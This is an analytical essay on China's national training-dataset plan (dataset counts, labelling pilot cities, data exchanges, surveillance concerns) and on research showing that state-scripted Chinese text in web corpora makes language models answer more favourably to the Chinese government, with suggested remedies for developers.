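Most of the 1,565 petabytes can't be text. At three bytes per character, that much plain text would be about 5 × 10¹⁷ characters, or some 330,000 trillion tokens. That is over a thousand times Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the world's usable public text.

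Video and sensor readings take up far more space than text. An hour of high-definition video takes up around 2 gigabytes, about the same as 3,300 Chinese books of 200,000 characters each. Xinhua says the June total is 547 times the digital resources of the National Library of China, which puts the library's whole digital collection at under 3 petabytes.

The size doesn't prove that the datasets contain little text, though. If one ten-thousandth of the June total were text, that would be 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. All the good Chinese text on the open web, estimated earlier at 3 to 7 trillion tokens, would take up only 14 to 34 terabytes, as much as one to three average datasets. A total in petabytes therefore doesn't show how much text there is. The NDA could show this by publishing the number of Chinese tokens.

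The growth is also uneven. Between March and June 2026, the number of datasets rose by about 4,000 and their total size by 605 petabytes, or about 150 terabytes per new dataset. This is about 18 times the earlier average. Perhaps a few organisations added huge video archives, existing datasets grew, or local officials began counting data they had left out before.

The city of Beijing is targeting 200 datasets, while the national count is 126,000. The two figures almost certainly count different kinds of datasets. The national count may include collections too small for a city trying to attract leading AI companies to announce.

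### The labelling cities

Labelling means adding information that a model can learn from, such as the outline of a tumour on a scan or the reason a legal argument fails. In December 2024, the government made the labelling industry a national priority in the NDRC's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025), which the NDA, the finance ministry and the labour ministry also signed.

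Seven cities are running pilot programmes: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个* (吴 and 刘, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 the cities had labelled more than 119 petabytes of data and had 140,000 people working in labelling. The draft plan would add more "innovation pilot zones" in stages.

The draft describes three ways to share the work between people and software:

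- A model proposes the labels and people correct them.
- People write the labels and a model checks them.
- One model proposes the labels and another checks them.

All three reduce the routine work left to people. The remaining work needs more knowledge, so the draft also proposes a register of certified experts. A doctor who explains each step of a diagnosis gives a model more to learn from than a worker who labels a thousand scans "pneumonia". According to People's Daily, officials at a November meeting in Xiamen described the same change from simple labels to labels for each step of a process.

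The draft also aims to widen employment by encouraging new graduates to take up data labelling. Li Changan, an economist in Beijing, says in Global Times' *China launches national committee to strengthen data-related talent development* that China's data workers and training courses don't yet match what the economy needs. The NDA and the education ministry now lead a committee that will reform vocational courses by 2030. Automatic labelling software partly conflicts with the employment aim, because it reduces the need for less skilled workers.

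### The national platform and the data exchanges

The National Dataset Management Service Platform began a trial run on 29 April 2026. The National Data Development Research Institute built and runs it under the NDA's guidance. According to Hoffman, its main functions let suppliers publish datasets and have their quality assessed, users search for datasets, and officials manage the catalogue and monitor what people are building.

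Officially, the system is "physically distributed but logically centralised". For example, a hospital in Chengdu can keep its scans on its own computers while a description of them appears in a catalogue that the whole country can search. This avoids the cost and risk of moving everything to one place. But a developer who finds the scans in the catalogue still has to reach an agreement with the hospital to get them, and the old obstacles of ownership, liability and price remain.

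Few datasets have reached the platform so far. By 31 May it had 1,350 datasets and 516 verified institutions, according to Xinhua's Korean service. By late August it had just over 1,700 datasets, according to a machine-written item on the financial site 金融界 (2026). That is about one in 74 of those in the national count, and new listings had slowed sharply after the first month. Some owners may not want others to know what they hold, and some datasets may be of no use to anyone else.

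The draft encourages owners to list their datasets on data exchanges, which are state-supervised marketplaces where organisations buy and sell data. The first opened in Guiyang, in south-western China, in 2014. An exchange checks both sides' identities and records each sale, which should make buyers more confident that the data is lawful. The draft also encourages owners to move from selling copies to selling continuous access or finished models.

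The draft also suggests exploring pricing data by the token. Token prices would be easy to calculate for text, but they would be a poor guide to its value. A million tokens of repetitive product descriptions would cost as much as a million tokens of expert medical reasoning, unless the price also reflected quality.

On 20 October 2026 the government founded the National Data Group, a centrally owned company set up mainly to develop and use data resources. etnet reports that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang attended the launch and told the company to help build data infrastructure. The company could become the large buyer and organiser that the exchanges lack, or a competitor with better access to government data than any private company.

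### Are AI developers using the datasets?

The official figures count datasets that organisations have built. They don't show how many datasets developers have trained on, or whether the models improved.

In August 2025 the NDA published a list of 104 exemplary datasets. According to the Jiangsu government's *Four Projects from Jiangsu Make the List of National Exemplary High-quality Dataset* (2025), they include one for inspecting power plants, one for China Mobile's research and development, and one of public credit files. A power company can clearly use the power plant dataset. But being listed is an award for building a dataset, and the list doesn't compare models trained with and without it.

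Sales are a better measure of demand, because buyers presumably expect to use what they pay for. TechNode reported that trades linked to AI training had totaled nearly 4 billion yuan ($552 million) by June 2025. That is about 114,000 yuan for each of the 35,000 datasets that existed then, and little more than a third of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its settlement with authors. But companies may well be using their own datasets without selling them, which sales figures would miss.

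Xinhua reports that the value of trade in companies' data products and services rose by 39.8% in 2025. This figure covers all kinds of data, including products unrelated to AI.

The NDA's own statements suggest that demand is a problem. In July 2026 it said it still had to bring about paid use of datasets. At the Xiamen meeting, officials said that developers used to ask whether there was any data, and now ask whether there is enough of the right data. The NDA's November draft on data rules, as reported by IT之家, encourages AI companies to set up data departments and to pay for data with money, other data or access to models, which would be less necessary if developers were already eager to buy.

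Outside experts blame the market's rules more than a lack of data. According to Macao News' *Planners set ‘Digital China’ agenda as data reforms take centre stage* (2026), they want clearer rights, workable ways of setting prices and credible valuations. The plan promises work on all three, mostly through trials. Its strongest tool may be government purchasing. If hospitals, ministries and state-owned enterprises budget for data, sellers will have customers, but officials may also buy datasets that nobody uses just to spend the budget.

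### The argument for state involvement

Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) argues that countries compete over the supply of good data. If so, a government has the same reason to support datasets as it has to support chip factories.

Fan, Li and colleagues at Yu's academy argue in *Research on high-quality dataset supply from the perspective of full life cycle demand* (2026) that developers used to improve models mainly by making everything bigger, but that industrial uses now drive progress. How well a model suits an industry then depends on the type, quality and supply of data. This explains why the plan starts from industries' needs rather than simply collecting as much material as possible.

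A state can also solve some problems that companies can't easily solve alone. If ten hospitals record blood pressure in ten formats, a developer who wants to combine the records has to convert them all. A common standard would help everyone, but each hospital loses little by keeping its own format, so none has much reason to pay for one. The same is true of a catalogue or a shared quality test. These are probably the most valuable parts of the plan, and they cost much less than building datasets.

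The argument for public funding is weaker for data that companies would produce anyway. Robot makers need recordings of movement whatever the National Data Administration does, and Unitree has already given some away. Public money might only replace what the companies would have spent.

CAICT has an interest in the policy too. It was one of six bodies that compiled the official guidelines for building high-quality datasets, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The institute that runs the national platform was another. The institute's head, Hu Jianbo, praised the plan on the day it was published for covering every stage of building a dataset, etnet reports.

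### Several programmes for the same factory

The plan also overlaps with other programmes. *Industrial Data Foundation to Boost AI-powered Manufacturing* (Tang, 2026) describes pilots for industrial datasets that the industry ministry launched in March 2026. The ministry's April programme with the NDA covers 20 industries, including steel, and aims to build industry general datasets for them by the end of 2026. The NDA plan also covers industrial manufacturing. A steelmaker in Shanghai could therefore qualify for three national programmes and a city one, all of which call for much the same dataset.

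The NDA plan warns regions that want to become labelling zones against following trends and duplicating one another's projects. Joint programmes and shared test results should also prevent some waste. But local officials have an incentive to announce their own dataset instead of paying for a neighbour's, especially where the city has set a numerical target.

Duplication does the most harm with text. If ten cities process the same national laws and textbooks, nine of the resulting datasets are redundant, while recordings of ten different factories can all be useful.

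### Does the plan also serve surveillance?

The plan covers 19 sectors, including public security, urban governance and social credit. Social credit is a group of government systems that record whether people and companies obey the law and pay their debts. The draft had 18 sectors, and the National Data Administration added social credit to the final version.

The police, the courts, the tax office and market regulators now each hold part of the information about a person's creditworthiness. According to Hoffman, common formats and a shared catalogue would make these records easier to combine, and models trained on them would make the systems more effective. Data exchanges also keep records of who bought what, and the 2021 Data Security Law requires them to give data to the police and state security bodies on demand.

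The final text openly names the sectors, which is good evidence that the plan has a security purpose. The NDA's list of model datasets includes public credit files, which shows that this work began before the plan. Hoffman accepts that there are commercial and administrative motives as well as political control.

How much the plan adds to surveillance is much less certain. The police could already demand data under the 2021 law, and a catalogue entry doesn't give them the records. Most of the datasets in Beijing's requests, such as engineering drawings and readings from robot hands, would contain little information about individuals. The risk is greatest with personal data that separate departments now hold, such as court, tax and health records. Developers of useful medical or legal models would also want those records combined, so the same reform could serve both surveillance and AI development.

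## What happens when the state supplies the training text?

A language model trained on official Chinese text gives answers more favourable to the Chinese government. Official text makes up a small share of the Chinese web, but a much larger share of its text about the country's leaders and institutions. Most datasets in the 2028 plan, such as recordings of factory machines, have no political content. The risk comes mainly from news, history and other general text, some of which Chinese state bodies already offer to developers abroad.

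### How much official text is in the training data?

The main evidence comes from six linked studies that Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). The researchers, from five American universities, began with two collections of text that the Chinese state had written or approved. The first contained 530,694 newspaper articles based on central government scripts, and the second contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

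They looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a free training corpus made from cleaned and deduplicated Common Crawl pages. Its Chinese part has 189.5 million documents. Their software divided each document into words, listed every run of five consecutive words, and compared the lists using cosine similarity. If neither document repeats a run, this is the number of runs they share divided by the square root of the product of the number of runs in each.

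Suppose a scripted article has 400 five-word runs, a web page has 900 because it also contains menus and comments, and they share 120. Their similarity is 120/√(400 × 900) = 120/600 = 0.2, the threshold the researchers used for a match. A page can therefore match when it contains less than a third of an article's runs. Two writers who describe the same meeting independently will rarely share 120 runs. People who checked matched pairs generally suspected copying, either from one document to the other or from a shared source.

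About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. It was highest for those that mentioned plenums, the full meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the average rate.

There were 41 times as many matched documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is a little unfair because it counts copies of official text anywhere on the web but only counts Wikipedia text on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, there were still 12 times as many matched documents.

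Only 12% of the matched documents were on a known government or news site, so counting state media by web address misses most of the copies. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted that way in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* and found that state media sites supply 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, another corpus built from Common Crawl.

The 1.64% figure includes pages that quote a speech to criticise it. But the two collections cover only part of what the state publishes, so the true share of official text is probably higher. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the search with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and about 90,000 transcripts from the main state television news programme.

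### How official text fills the gaps

The state can raise its share of the text on a subject by publishing more or by removing what others write. In a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 Chinese pages, 1,000 discuss a certain party meeting.

| What happens | Official pages | Other pages | Official share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Censors delete 600 of the other pages | 100 | 300 | 25% |
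| Websites reprint the official account 100 more times | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| Half of the remaining independent pages block crawlers | 200 | 150 | 57% |

Official text still makes up only 0.2% of the corpus, so a developer who checked the overall mix would see nothing odd. But in the training text about the meeting, the official wording is now more common than any other. The official pages also repeat the same phrases, which makes them easier for a model to learn than 150 pages by 150 different writers.

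The deletion of independent text also affects reference works. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) cites earlier research on two encyclopedias that developers often use to train models: Baidu's, which is heavily censored, and Chinese Wikipedia, which is uncensored but blocked in China.

The last row of the table has a real counterpart in English web data. Li and colleagues divided the world's state and public media into outlets with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and outlets that governments control. In English web crawls, the controlled outlets' share of pages from the two groups rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share rose fastest after mid-2024, when independent outlets blocked crawlers and their page counts fell several-fold, while the controlled outlets' page counts changed much less. Part of the rise occurred because American government broadcasters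 were relabeled as controlled, but with the 2022 labels the share still reached 82%. The figures exclude private newspapers, and state and public media together supplied only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025.

State media can supply a much larger share of the text in a small language. Li and colleagues found that state media account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2. Beijing's share must be smaller, because the figure covers every country's state media. That total may include Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster that long published in Uyghur and that the study's database now classes as state-controlled.

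Official text can also supply useful information that the training data would otherwise lack. In a small study of national vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health bodies influence models in a similar way. A parent who asks when a child needs a measles vaccine is probably better off with an answer based on the health ministry's text than on a forum's.

### Does official text change a model's answers?

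Finding official text in a corpus doesn't prove that it affects the model. To test this, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training data, and trained copies of it further on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
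- ordinary CulturaX pages, without any that resembled the state's text

Each copy received up to 64,000 documents. The researchers then trained all the copies on the same English data to answer questions, and asked them, in Chinese, 144 questions about Chinese politics. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

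After being retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also moved the answers in Beijing's favour, but by less. So some of the effect comes from training on Chinese text in general, and some from the scripts.

One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on scripted news answered no and called China a democratic country. The copy trained on other state-controlled news also answered no, but described the system as a hybrid.

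The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with simplified Chinese. It was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and somewhat smaller in Korean, and English answers changed too.

The experiment shows that official text can cause the change, but it probably exaggerates the effect on a large commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the official articles last, and the most recent training text tends to influence a model most. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. The percentages also measure how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so an 80% result could come from many small changes in tone.

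### The same question in Chinese and English

American companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs of official text in commercial models' output. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state's articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether its continuation closely matched the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced a close match for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the wording was in the models' training data. The test doesn't show how much of that data was official, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise.

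The researchers then asked the models political questions in both languages. If official Chinese text affects answers in Chinese more than answers in English, the Chinese answers should be more favorable to Beijing. To hide each answer's original language from the judges, the researchers translated each one so that the judges compared both in the same language.

Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China and 191 questions about other subjects. They rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable 75.3% of the time on the China questions and 52.8% on the others, which is close to chance. The researchers also used models to judge answers to 828 questions about six countries. The table gives the results for China.

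| Model | Judge | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Nine people | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | Claude Opus | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus | Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Some of the models judged their own answers, which is a weakness, but a correction based on human judgments hardly changed the results. The pattern also held for 822 questions that real users had asked ChatGPT and 130 from users of the Chinese sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu.

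Another explanation is that people everywhere write more kindly about their own country in their own language. The sixth study tests this with 4,941 questions about 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Answers in the local language were more favourable to those in power where the press was less free. Where the press was freest, the two Claude models' answers were almost equally favourable in the local language and English, and the GPT models' answers were sometimes less favourable in the local language. National pride alone would not produce that pattern. But the result is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom may differ in other ways, including how much text they have online.

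These models are now old. When the paper came out, the researchers repeated the studies on newer ones, and they report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the findings held, including for GPT-5.5. Unlike the original, the new country comparison leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, according to its method page, *Cross-National Audit*. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions, against 2.5% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's result therefore covers only the two-thirds of questions it answered, which may be the milder ones.

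Training text is only one way for a government to influence a model. DeepSeek's R1 gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. But China also requires developers to restrict politically sensitive content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out, so the training data may not be the main reason.

American models can also be cautious for reasons other than official text. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a test by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. Ten models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% of those about five freer countries. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned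 laws against insulting the monarch or other criminal restrictions. A model could have learned about those laws from accurate sources.

### China's datasets abroad

The Chinese government can publish training data directly, as well as having its newspapers picked up by foreign crawlers. Pierson and Wang report that government laboratories and state-owned media have put large datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers around the world share code and data. The largest is WanJuan, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose Chinese text includes history, law, current events, medicine, sport and literature. Its stated aim is to match "mainstream Chinese values". It is also available in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese.

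In July 2026, China pledged to share data with developing countries to help them build their own AI systems. It made the pledge at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which dozens of those countries attended.

Pierson and Wang also write that the 2028 plan calls on China to share its datasets worldwide. The draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan* (2026) is much vaguer. It encourages organisations that build datasets to "actively participate in the development of the global data ecosystem", which could equally mean giving data away, selling it or helping to write international standards. Another item encourages public-interest institutions to offer basic datasets to society as public goods, but doesn't mention other countries. The final version may be stronger, but much of the draft is about getting people to pay for data, which seems at odds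 with giving it all away. The July pledge and the existing downloads are better evidence of an export policy than the plan is.

It is harder to tell who uses the data. Pierson and Wang write that developers could build on WanJuan, but they name no foreign company that has done so. Download counts wouldn't show who trains on it, because people also download datasets to study them. Developers can also train on WanJuan through OpenCSG's larger dataset, which includes some 18 million WanJuan documents.

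A small developer abroad would probably take an existing open model and train it further on the new data. Waight and colleagues did much the same with Llama 2, so the recency effect makes their experiment a better guide here than it is to GPT-4o. But much of WanJuan may be closer to the ordinary web pages in the experiment than to the scripted news, and its medical and sports articles should have little political effect.

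The Thai and Vietnamese versions may matter more than the Chinese one. Chinese developers already have trillions of tokens of Chinese text, while developers working in languages with much less good text may come to depend on one large free collection.

### Whose view of China?

Chinese researchers have a reasonable complaint about English-heavy data. In the Beijing Institute of Technology's 2023 test, ChatGPT made basic mistakes about China, such as confusing two classic novels, *Journey to the West* and *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Reliable Chinese text should help correct such errors, and it doesn't need to come from the state, since Chinese Wikipedia, for example, covers both novels.

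The researchers also had a different complaint, that ChatGPT produced a lot of "biased commentary about China" and did not evade political questions. Answering a question about Taiwan is not in itself a factual mistake, and keeping a model from answering requires a content rule rather than more data.

Waight and colleagues compared the answers with English ones, and measured how favourable they were, not how accurate. Some English answers may be too harsh, since people outside China write much of the English text about it. The United States also has more English-language state media pages in the web crawls than any other country, 15.7 million against China's 2.35 million. But the same crawls include English-language criticism of Washington, some of it from American newspapers, while Chinese censors remove much of the equivalent criticism of Beijing.

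Foreign critics worry mainly about the effects of exported data. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Pierson and Wang that such data would give authoritarian states more power over a chatbot's values. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects free data and cheap Chinese models to tie developing countries to Chinese technology, which would help Chinese companies and increase the Party's influence.

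Both are predictions, and how far they come true will depend on the amount of foreign use. There is stronger evidence that official text already affects American models, but the researchers found no sign that governments had deliberately tried to influence them, according to Good Authority, which expects governments to try in the future. China wrote its newspaper scripts for Chinese readers, and the models learned from the scripts because they were free to crawl.

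### What could developers do?

The simplest remedy, dropping state media sites from the training data, would accomplish little for Chinese. A developer could identify the sites using labels that Li and colleagues have published for outlets in 173 countries, with seven levels of government control. But the filter would remove only about 0.2% of the Chinese pages and leave most copies of official text in place, because 88% of the documents that matched official text in CulturaX were not on known government or news sites.

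A developer could catch more by comparing the text itself in its corpus with a collection of official articles, as Waight and colleagues did, and would lose only 1.64% of its Chinese documents. But deleting official text doesn't bring back what the censors removed. In the invented example, the developer would be left with 150 independent pages out of the original 900. The model would also know less about the Party's positions, so it would be worse at explaining them.

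Keeping the official text and labelling it may therefore work better. If each document began with the name of its source, the model could learn that a claim comes from the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, instead of learning it as a plain fact. Developers would need text matching to trace copies on other websites back to their source. The model might still leave the source out of its answers, so developers would have to test whether it does.

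Developers could also add more independent Chinese writing, for example by licensing books and newspapers from Taiwan and Hong Kong. Repeating a small source wouldn't be enough. Chinese Wikipedia makes up only 0.04% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, so even training on it four times would bring it to only about a tenth of the amount of matched official text. Developers in China have less freedom to do any of this because the content rules exclude much of the critical material.

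Changing the model after pretraining could hide the problem without solving it. For example, a company could translate every Chinese question into English before the model answers it. This would make the answers agree across languages, but it would also discard much of what the model had learned from Chinese sources, good and bad.

Disclosure would at least let outsiders check training data for official text. Waight and colleagues could measure it in CulturaX because anyone can download that dataset, and Good Authority calls for more openness about commercial training data. A company could run the same matching test and publish the percentages for a few political subjects in each language, without releasing its whole corpus. The publisher of a dataset like WanJuan should also explain what its filters removed, since users can't tell from the remaining text.

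Readers also need to know where a chatbot's answer comes from. Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, told Pierson and Wang that people would react differently to an answer if they knew it came from the People's Daily. Disclosure is easiest when a chatbot looks up documents before it answers, because it can link to them, but the answer can still be wrong. Li and colleagues gave four older models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories and let them consult state media. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 combinations of model and sources, rose in 2 and stayed about the same in 6. Wikipedia is a debatable standard for who owns a disputed territory, but the experiment also tested whether a model gave the same answer in different languages. Answers were more consistent when the models could consult the state media of every country that claimed a territory, instead of only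 one.
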